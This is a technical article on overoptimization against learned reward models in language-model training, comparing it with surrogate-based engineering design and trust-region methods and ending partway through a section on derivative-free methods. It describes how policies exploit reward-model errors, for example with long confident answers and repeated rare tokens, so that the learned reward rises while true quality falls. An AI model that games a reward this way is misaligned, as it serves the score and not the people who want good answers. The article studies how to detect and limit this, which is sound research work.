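# Limiting optimization against learned reward models: what surrogate-based optimization theory implies

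## Learned rewards, surrogate models and the problem they share

Overoptimization means optimizing an approximate measure of quality past the point where the quality itself stops improving. Developers of language models encounter it when they train a model against a learned reward, which is a score from a neural network trained to predict human judgements. The model's answers improve early in training, but later they get worse while the score keeps rising, because the model has started to learn to produce answers that the network overrates. Engineers knew a version of this problem in the 1990s. They search for good designs for wings, rotor blades and electronic packages using approximations that need much less computation than the full simulations, and they have methods for this with convergence proofs. Whether those methods can help with learned rewards depends on which of the methods' conditions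 a learned reward meets.

### From comparisons to a score

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats writing text as a decision problem in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each action simply appends its token to the text. The reward is missing, because a summary or a piece of advice doesn't end with a winner as a game of Go does. Developers therefore have to build the reward from data about what people prefer.

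Usually the data are comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is often easier and more reliable than giving each response a mark, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects these picks to scores. It assumes that response A has some score a, that response B has some score b, and that the chance of a person preferring A depends only on the gap between them:

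P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, as Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Each pair of responses in the data has a loss, −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Developers commonly go through the data only once, because further passes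 risk overfitting. The datasets are modest in size; by Lambert's account, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

The space of possible responses is far larger than any dataset of comparisons can cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device", and adds that the regions of this space without comparisons become important once a policy is optimized against the model.

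### Training a policy, and measuring how far it moves

A policy is a system that produces responses with certain probabilities, and here it is a language model. To train it, developers give it prompts, and the reward model scores each response it generates. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times. Learned rewards are appealing because no human needs to read anything while the cycle runs, but this is also dangerous because only the score corrects the policy.

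Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure from overfitting, in which a model does better on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. A policy that overoptimizes earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer reflect what users want. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model. Experimenters have measured this rise and fall against how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

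The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy p and a reference policy q, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y, and natural logarithms give a result in nats. Suppose the reference policy answers a question briefly 90% of the time and at length 10% of the time, and training makes the split even. The long answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80 and the short answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29, so the divergence is 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.37 nats, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

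Most of the 0.51 comes from the answer that used to be rare. In general, this version of the formula is large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy would seldom give. Developers can estimate it in practice by sampling responses from the current policy, looking up the probability that each policy assigns to them, and averaging the difference between the log probabilities. Lambert writes that much of the study of this kind of training concerns how to use a "KL budget", meaning how much improvement a given amount of divergence can produce.

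### Surrogates in engineering design

A surrogate is any approximation that someone optimizes in place of a true objective that is much harder to evaluate. In the aerodynamic problems collected in *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), one full airflow simulation of a passenger car takes about 90 processor-hours, while the surrogate takes 0.02. Simulating a delta wing takes about 450 processor-hours, while the surrogate takes a tenth of a second on a graphics processor. Trying ten thousand shapes is realistic only with the surrogate.

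Engineers build a surrogate by simulating a set of sample designs and fitting a function to the results, using anything from a simple polynomial to a neural network. In *Recent advances in surrogate-based optimization*, Forrester and Keane describe a loop in which engineers choose the variables, simulate some initial designs, fit the surrogate, search it for promising new designs, simulate those, and refit the surrogate to the enlarged data. At any stage, Forrester and Keane count the design with the best simulated value as the best, even if the surrogate predicts a better value for another. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) recommends a similar rule for car aerodynamics, called "screen-and-escalate", in which the surrogate ranks large batches of shapes and engineers run full simulations to decide on the few that matter.

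In *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998) worked on a helicopter rotor blade with 31 design variables, where one simulation took between 20 minutes and several days. They found that the standard practice in engineering was to fit a surrogate, minimize it, and run the true simulation once at the minimum to check the result. They called this a one-shot approach and pointed out that it leaves open the embarrassing question of what to do when, as often happens, the answer is not good enough. Training a policy at length against a reward model that nobody updates, and then evaluating the finished policy, looks a lot like the same approach, though this comparison is an inference, if a fairly direct one.

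The one-shot answer often disappoints because an optimizer seeks the designs that the surrogate rates best, and some of those ratings are good only because the surrogate is wrong. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) gives an example. The task was to choose layer thicknesses and a ceramic for a power-electronics module, using surrogates built from 60 simulated designs. Each simulation took about 2.9 hours. The optimizers selected designs at the edges of the permitted range. When Yeh simulated those designs, the predictions of warping had a mean error of 0.5%, but the predictions of stress in the ceramic were too optimistic by up to 26%. Two rounds of new simulations, fed back into the surrogate, cut the stress error to between 1% and 10%. No design confirmed by simulation beat the best design in the original database on ceramic stress. The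 stress figures depend somewhat on how finely the simulation divides the material, and Yeh treats them as indicative. Still, the large difference between the warping and stress errors shows that accurate predictions of one output do not guarantee accurate predictions of another, even for the same designs.

Good accuracy on held-out data offers little protection either. In a car-design task in *ShapeBench*, every optimizer reported very low drag, but the cars had visibly unrealistic, drooping rears. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of components for millimetre-wave circuits, uses "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target almost perfectly on the surrogate but misses it badly in the true solver, even though the surrogate did well on held-out data. Held-out data normally come from the same region as the training data, and the optimizer leaves that region. A reward model with high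 accuracy on held-out comparisons is vulnerable for the same reason.

The parts of the two problems match as follows, with a design in the place of a policy.

| Engineering design | Training on a learned reward |
|---|---|
| True objective, such as simulated drag | True reward, the quality that people really want |
| Surrogate, fitted to simulated designs | Learned reward, fitted to human comparisons |
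| Simulation run | Fresh human judgement of new responses |
| Move limit | Limit on how far the policy may change |

A simulation run and a fresh round of human judgement are both truth checks, meaning that each evaluates a candidate by the true objective. A move limit caps how far the design may travel from its current position in one round of optimization. In *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues say that engineers set these limits by intuition, often successfully, but say they know of no convergence proof for the practice. Trust-region algorithms instead use a rule that widens or narrows the limit according to how accurate the surrogate's latest predictions were.

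Optimizing a policy against a learned reward still differs from designing a rotor blade in three ways. A policy is a probability distribution over texts, not a list of 31 numbers like the blade. Two annotators may disagree about the same texts, while running the same simulation code twice on one blade normally gives the same answer. Booker and colleagues also chose their first sample designs to fill the whole permitted region, which no dataset of comparisons could do for the space of possible texts.

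### An example with one number

The following toy problem, invented for illustration, has all the parts in the table and is simple enough to solve exactly. A response is a single number y. The reference policy draws y from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is 2y − y², which is highest at y = 1 and decreases on both sides.

Suppose that a developer collects many responses from the reference policy, finds out their true rewards, and fits a straight line to them by least squares. (Real reward models learn from comparisons, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The best line, 2y − 1, is the learned reward. It fits reasonably well, since its average error on reference samples is zero and it accounts for two thirds of the variance in the true reward, but it misses the true reward's curvature. Fitting a quadratic would recover the true reward exactly, so the restriction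 to a line represents whatever error remains in a real reward model despite its developers' best efforts.

Training then moves the policy's mean from 0 to x and leaves the variance at 1. Expected learned reward rises by 2x, while expected true reward changes by 2x − x². The KL divergence from the reference policy is x²/2.

| Mean of the policy, x | KL divergence (nats) | Change in learned reward | Change in true reward |
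|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | +6 | −3 |

True reward peaks at x = 1, returns to its starting level at x = 2, and then falls without limit, while the learned reward keeps rising at a constant rate. The learned reward overstates the gain by x², which in this example is always twice the KL divergence. Although the policy in the table moves only the mean, no other policy with the same KL divergence achieves a higher learned reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the general formula for the policy that best trades learned reward against KL divergence. When the reference is normal and the learned reward is linear, that formula yields a shifted normal distribution with the same variance.

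### Three ways to limit the pressure

A KL penalty subtracts from the learned reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy, so moving further from that policy is worthwhile only if the learned reward rises by more than the penalty. Lambert calls it the most popular form of restraint in this kind of training as of 2026. Conservative offline model-based optimization, which comes from design problems where no new experiments are possible, changes the surrogate so that it gives low estimates where data are scarce. Filter rules, which come from constrained optimization, are applied after each candidate is generated, and they keep the candidate unless an earlier one was at least as good on both the objective and the constraint violation.

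For each of them, the question is what limits the optimization pressure and what information that limit requires. In the toy problem, the policy should stop at x = 1, but neither of the two quantities that a developer can compute without a truth check indicates this. The learned reward rises by two points per unit on both sides of x = 1, and the KL divergence passes smoothly through 0.5. A penalty stops the policy there only if someone has chosen the right strength, which requires information from another source. A single truth check at x = 2 would show a gain of zero, where the learned reward predicted a gain of four.

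## How true reward rises and falls as a policy is optimized

We can derive the curve of true reward algebraically in the toy problem, but for a language model we have to measure it, which means finding the true reward of thousands of responses at many stages of optimization. Human judgements on that scale cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

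### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their "gold" model and defined its score as the true reward. They made 100,000 comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt, always labelling the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set 10% of the comparisons aside for testing and used the rest to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each learned reward and tracked the gold score during optimization.

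Their two optimizers were best-of-n and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. The formula for its KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, so the real divergence may be smaller.

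One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a description of a tornado full of sharp debris. The learned reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single prompt jump around like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

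### Two fitted laws

In the averages, the gold score rose and then fell under both optimizers. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. R peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. The derivative is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β ln d for reinforcement learning.

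| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at | d = α/2β | d = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain back to zero at | d = α/β, 4 times the peak's KL | d = exp(α/β), about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The toy problem follows the best-of-n law exactly. Its KL divergence is x²/2, so x = √2·d, and the true gain 2x − x² becomes d(2√2 − 2d). This is the law with α = 2√2 and β = 2, and it peaks at d = 0.71, or a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, as before. Fitting a straight line to a curved objective is therefore enough to produce this shape, although real reward models may fail in other ways.

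Gao and colleagues chose both formulas empirically, so it matters how well they predict new data. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted later results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning test was weaker because they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and extended it over a part they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold when d is very small, but the finite-slope version they tried, which added no extra parameter, extrapolated substantially worse.

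Larger reward models delayed the decline. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β shrank smoothly as the model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a held-out loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

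### Why KL divergence does not compare optimizers

For a single optimizer, true reward follows a smooth curve with a predictable peak when plotted against KL divergence from the initial policy. KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure between optimizers, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain and the same amount of overoptimization. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows roughly as ln n. PPO builds each step on the last one, so its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a KL penalty only made PPO stop earlier on the same curve.

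More fundamentally, KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects the reward. If a policy learns to prefer one of two synonyms, KL rises even if the choice affects neither the learned reward nor the gold score. A small change that exploits a weakness in the reward model can greatly reduce the true reward while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned reward instead of KL, the two optimizers looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score.

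*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a legal reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007 nats. Training software often logs a per-token average, and if this figure is a per-token average, the divergence for whole responses is much larger. Even so, a KL budget carried over from another experiment could easily have missed the decline.

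### Noise, and responses unlike the data

A learned reward can disappoint without making anything worse. Suppose that the learned reward S equals the true reward R plus independent noise Z, and that both R and Z are normally distributed. Among responses with learned reward s, the average true reward is

E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[R] − E[Z]) × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(Z))

If the true reward R and the noise Z have equal variances and Z has mean zero, a response that scores two points above average is only one point better in true reward on average, and the other point is noise. Because a positive fraction of the extra score reflects true reward, choosing a response with a higher score s always raises the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues call the gap between score and true reward regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it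 becomes a target.

The gold score did fall in their experiments, so this simple kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy leaves the region of the training data, as the optimizers of engineering designs did. For instance, longer answers may always be better within the data, so the reward model learns to reward length without limit. In their view, noise explains why α is smaller than the slope of the learned reward, and β reflects failure outside the data. This is plausible, but they didn't run an experiment that separates the two effects.

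Theory gives some support to the idea that true reward rises and then falls. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the effect of keeping only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises. They assumed that errors in the learned reward are independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit. If extreme errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), the average true reward grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, and the gain in average true reward shrinks back to zero. Heavy-tailed errors could therefore make true reward rise and then fall, but only back to the initial policy's level. The open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text.

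True reward can end up below its starting level only if the errors are related to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average of the goal approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold as the threshold rises. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps this factor positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so harder selection lowers the average of the goal from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur with the worst values of the goal, so optimization drives the goal to its minimum.

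If true reward rises early and then falls below its starting level, that therefore suggests the learned reward tracks quality among ordinary responses but overrates bad responses among unusual ones, which is roughly what extremal Goodhart means.

### How much data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever the method, the expected gain in true reward over the initial policy is at most

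σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound. The initial policy chooses without information about rewards, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality then shows that a policy K nats from the initial one gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

The other half concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected advantage of the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

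With p = 1 and 600 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 7.1 nats, and any KL beyond that can't raise the bound. With 300,000 comparisons, the useful KL budget rises to about 13.3 nats. For best-of-n, these budgets correspond to roughly 3,300 and 1.6 million samples. The 500-fold increase in data raises the bound on the gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, up to a constant factor, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). In this example that gives 3.5 and 6.7 nats, so these results determine the useful budget only to within about a factor of two.

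Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward models and clean labels, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. They also tested labels with random noise, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, and an idealized form of KL-penalized training. The line in √(ln M) explained more than 94% of the variance in every setting.

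There is thus good evidence that growth with data is very slow, at least when a gold model supplies the labels, but the square root is less certain. A line in ln M fitted the smallest models almost as well (99.0%) as √(ln M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, √(ln M) fitted the two larger sizes better.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the design also cannot separate the effect of more data from that of more varied prompts. In addition, n = 8,192 corresponds to only 8 nats, so with p = 1 the bound would stop depending on M at around 1,500 comparisons, but the measured peaks kept growing far beyond that. Perhaps p is far below 1 in practice, or real reward models fall well short of the bound. Either way, the fits show how the peak gain grows with M but give little guidance on which KL budget a developer should choose.

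### A learned reward that cannot be overoptimized

The proof that the gain is attainable bears on the cause of the decline, because it uses a learned reward for which the decline doesn't occur in expectation. This learned reward is the posterior mean, which is the average true reward of a response given all the comparisons. For a response that nobody has compared with another, it is the overall average. Any policy's expected true reward equals its expected learned reward when the learned reward is the posterior mean. A larger KL budget only adds policies to choose from, so the best expected learned reward can't fall. The expected true reward therefore can't fall either, and its curve rises and levels off.

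Yet in this model the comparisons are few, the labels may be noisy, and optimization may be arbitrarily strong, so these conditions alone can't cause a decline. This is an inference from the proof, but Aouad and colleagues describe a budget that grows faster than ln(pM) as a risk of overoptimization. If the inference is right, the decline comes from the difference between the learned reward and the posterior mean, above all on responses about which the data contain little information. In the toy problem, for example, fewer than one reference sample in 700 lies beyond y = 3, yet the fitted line assigns y = 3 a score of 5, when its true reward is −3.

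Developers can't compute the posterior mean, because that would require the right prior beliefs about the true reward of every possible text. The guarantee also holds only on average over those beliefs, so the true reward may still fall in a single case. Even so, the result suggests that developers could prevent the decline by changing how a reward model scores unfamiliar responses, not only by limiting KL.

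### The same curve without a reward model

Some methods have no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but scores a response y as a constant times ln[p(y)/q(y)], where p is the policy and q the reference policy. A smaller constant lets the policy move further from q.

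Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. When the KL penalty coefficient was small, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest, when trained with IPO, hardly overoptimized.

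Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two laws.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss not determining how much probability goes to responses that nobody has judged. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison in which A beat B and another in which B beat A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether A and B get 50% each or nearly all the probability goes to the unjudged third response. Training on a real dataset can likewise shift probability onto unjudged text without increasing the loss. In an experiment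 on a small artificial problem with a single comparison, all three methods did this.

### Replications and exceptions

Not every flawed learned reward makes true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. It still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n does no harm with it.

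*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true reward can change as n grows. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper repeats the gold-model experiment with small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise. The rise and fall was clearest with less data and noisier labels. In some runs true reward fell from the start, and in others it stayed flat or fell before improving late.

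True reward under best-of-n can have more than one turning point, although they also state a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. For example, let u be a response's rank by learned reward, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be u − 0.5u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰. The expected true reward then peaks at 0.682 when n = 7, falls to 0.630 near n = 57, and later climbs towards 0.7. The theorem does hold if true reward rises with u up to some point and only falls after it. A developer who sees true reward fall between two truth checks therefore can't be sure that it would keep falling.

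The most recent large experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). Its reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one, either directly or after written reasoning. The policies were trained with online DPO, which keeps collecting the reward model's choices on new responses. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies. By the end of training, policies had fallen an average of 60 rating points from their peak when the reward model answered directly, and 130 when it reasoned first. In one run with a reasoning reward model, the rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501.

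With a reasoning judge, true reward peaked sooner for larger policies, at about step 320 for the policy with 4 billion parameters and about step 130 for the one with 8 billion. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on the position of the peak, though they measured it in KL rather than steps. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set also didn't reliably predict how good the policies trained with it would be. A judge with 79.2% accuracy trained better policies than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

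The clearest counter-evidence comes from weakening the pull towards the reference policy. When Raychev and colleagues weakened it by a factor of 50, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. In their KL records, which are smoothed and incomplete, even the least restrained policy had reached only about 0.9 nats when its gold rating peaked, so these runs may have ended before any serious decline could begin.

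A policy may also get a high gold rating despite a problem that the gold model does not detect. In one of the setups with a direct-answer judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line.

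## Trust-region management and what its convergence theorems guarantee

In most of the gold-model experiments true reward peaked, but where it peaked depended on the reward model, its data and the optimizer, so a developer can't look it up in advance. Trust-region algorithms can be used without this information. They optimize a surrogate over a short distance, check the result against the true objective, and use that check to decide whether to keep the step and how far the next one may go.

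### One round of the algorithm

Alexandrov and colleagues showed that a classical algorithm, whose surrogates had almost always been quadratic, works with any surrogate that meets a few mild conditions. They minimize a cost, and maximizing a reward only changes the signs. Let f be the true objective, m the surrogate and x the current design. The trust region is the neighbourhood of x, with radius Δ, that the optimizer may search. One round goes as follows.

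1. Build a surrogate m that has the same value and the same gradient as f at x. This agreement is first-order consistency.
2. Optimize m among the designs within distance Δ of x. The result is a proposed step s. Any optimizer will do, and it can run for many iterations, because none of them needs the true objective.
3. Run a truth check to find f(x + s).
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement: r = [f(x + s) − f(x)] / [m(x + s) − m(x)].
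5. Move to x + s if f improved. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Set the next radius. If r is below 0.10, shrink the radius to a fraction of the step's length, such as half. If r is above 0.75, enlarge it, for instance by doubling, up to a fixed maximum. In between, make it equal to the length of the step just tried.

The thresholds 0.10 and 0.75 are typical values, not requirements. The ratio test is one-sided. If the true gain is twice the predicted gain, the surrogate was badly wrong, but r is 2 and the radius still grows. Alexandrov and colleagues allow this because the aim is to find improvements, which a surrogate can do without describing the objective accurately.

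The first step is the hardest for the engineers because it requires the true gradient. If they can compute it, they can correct almost any surrogate to match. One method is to compute the ratio of f to the surrogate at x, along with the ratio's gradient, and multiply the surrogate by the resulting linear approximation of the ratio. The corrected model agrees with f in value and gradient at x, and keeps much of the surrogate's shape farther away.

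After rejecting a step, the algorithm optimizes the surrogate again within a smaller radius, which can change the step's direction as well as its length. Alexandrov and colleagues explain why only shortening the rejected step can fail. Suppose the optimizer moves on the surrogate from A to B and then from B to C. The move from A to B starts in a direction that improves f, because the gradients of f and the surrogate match at A. But the straight line from A to C may make f worse from the start, in which case no fraction of that step would help.

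### The toy problem again

In the toy problem, the design is the policy's mean, x. The true reward averages 2x − x² − 1 over the policy's responses, and the learned reward averages 2x − 1. At x = 0, both averages equal −1 and have slope 2, so the fitted line happens to be first-order consistent at the reference policy. The trust-region method starts there with a radius of 2.

| Round | Current mean | Radius | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
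|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Accept, keep the radius |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | none | Stop |

Before round 3, the developer draws new responses from the policy with mean 1, measures their true rewards and fits a new line. The line is flat, so the surrogate predicts no gain in either direction and the policy stops at the true optimum.

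The starting radius was a lucky choice because half of it was exactly the distance to the optimum. With a radius of 1.5, the model predicts a gain of 3 from the first step, but the actual gain is 0.75. The developer accepts the step and overshoots to x = 1.5, where the refitted slope is −1. A step of 1.5 back to x = 0 fails, and a step of 0.75 succeeds. From then on, the distance to the optimum halves with every two truth checks, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on. For a step of length s towards an optimum at distance d, the ratio of actual to predicted gain is r = 1 − s/(2d). The ratio is low or negative for long steps and approaches 1 as the step shrinks.

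The same example shows how a fixed move limit can fail. Suppose the limit is always 2 and the developer refits the line after every move. The policy goes from x = 0 to x = 2, where the new slope is −2, then back to x = 0, and repeats this forever. Rejecting steps that bring no improvement doesn't help if the limit stays fixed, because the unchanged surrogate produces the same failed step again. With a limit of 0.3, the policy gets closer to the optimum but ends up alternating between 0.9 and 1.2. To choose a limit that works here, a developer would need to know the distance to the optimum.

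### The theorem and its conditions

Alexandrov and colleagues rely on a theorem that M. J. D. Powell published in 1975. It has four conditions:

- The true objective is bounded: a reward has a ceiling, or a cost has a floor.
- The gradient of the true objective is uniformly continuous, so it can't jump anywhere.
- The curvature of the surrogates stays below one fixed bound in every round.
- Each step achieves, on the surrogate, at least a fixed fraction of the improvement available along the gradient.

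In symbols, with g for the true gradient at x, the last condition is

m(x + s) − m(x) ≥ β‖g‖ min(Δ, ‖g‖/C)

where β and C are positive constants that stay the same in every round. The product ‖g‖Δ is the gain from walking straight uphill to the edge of the trust region, if the objective were linear. The term with C covers cases in which the surrogate curves so much that it is better to stop before the edge. This condition is easy to meet, and it means the optimizer never has to find the best point in the region.

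Under these conditions, the gradient of the true objective comes as close to zero as anyone likes, from any starting point. How firmly it stays there depends on the rule for accepting steps. If the algorithm accepts every improvement, however small, the theorem gives only a lower limit of zero: some rounds have tiny gradients, but larger ones may return in between. If it accepts a step only when r exceeds a fixed positive number, the gradients tend to zero and stay small. (Filter rules replace this test with one that also looks at constraint violations.)

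In trust-region theory, "global convergence" means convergence from any starting point to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. That point may be only a local optimum.

The toy problem meets all four conditions. Its true average reward never exceeds 0, its gradient changes at a constant rate, its surrogates are straight lines, and each step goes as far along the gradient as the radius allows. It is much less clear whether learned rewards for language models meet these conditions.

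### Why the rejections must end

Chaudhry and Scheinberg (2025), in *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods*, give a short proof for a slightly stricter setting, in which the true gradient changes at a bounded rate. Suppose the gradient at x has length g, which is not zero. Since the surrogate matches f closely at x, its error within the trust region is at most κΔ² for some constant κ. For small radii, the improvement it predicts is at least cgΔ for another constant c. The ratio therefore satisfies

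r ≥ 1 − κΔ²/(cgΔ) = 1 − κΔ/(cg)

Each rejection makes Δ smaller, which pushes the right-hand side towards 1, because the surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the radius while the predicted gain shrinks only in proportion to it. After a limited number of rejections, r must exceed the threshold, and the algorithm accepts a step.

The rest of the proof bounds the number of rounds. As long as the gradient is longer than some tolerance ε, the radius can't fall below a constant times ε, and each accepted step improves the true objective by at least a constant times ε². Because the objective is bounded, the number of accepted steps is limited. The number of rejections can't greatly exceed the number of acceptances, because the radius has a lower bound and, in this version, each rejection shrinks it by the same factor by which each acceptance enlarges it. The total number of rounds before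 the gradient falls to ε is therefore at most of order 1/ε², so reaching a gradient ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many rounds.

### Surrogates without true gradients

Many simulations return a value and no gradient, and the same goes for human judgements. The theory then replaces exact agreement at x with a weaker condition. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019), in *Derivative-Free Optimization Methods*, call a surrogate fully linear on a trust region if, at every point x + s in the region,

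|m(x + s) − f(x + s)| ≤ κ₁Δ² and ‖∇m(x + s) − ∇f(x + s)‖ ≤ κ₂Δ

with constants κ₁ and κ₂ that don't change from round to round. Halving the radius must cut the permitted error in value to a quarter and the permitted error in gradient to a half. A surrogate can be quite inaccurate on a large region and still qualify, provided that its errors shrink this fast when the region does.

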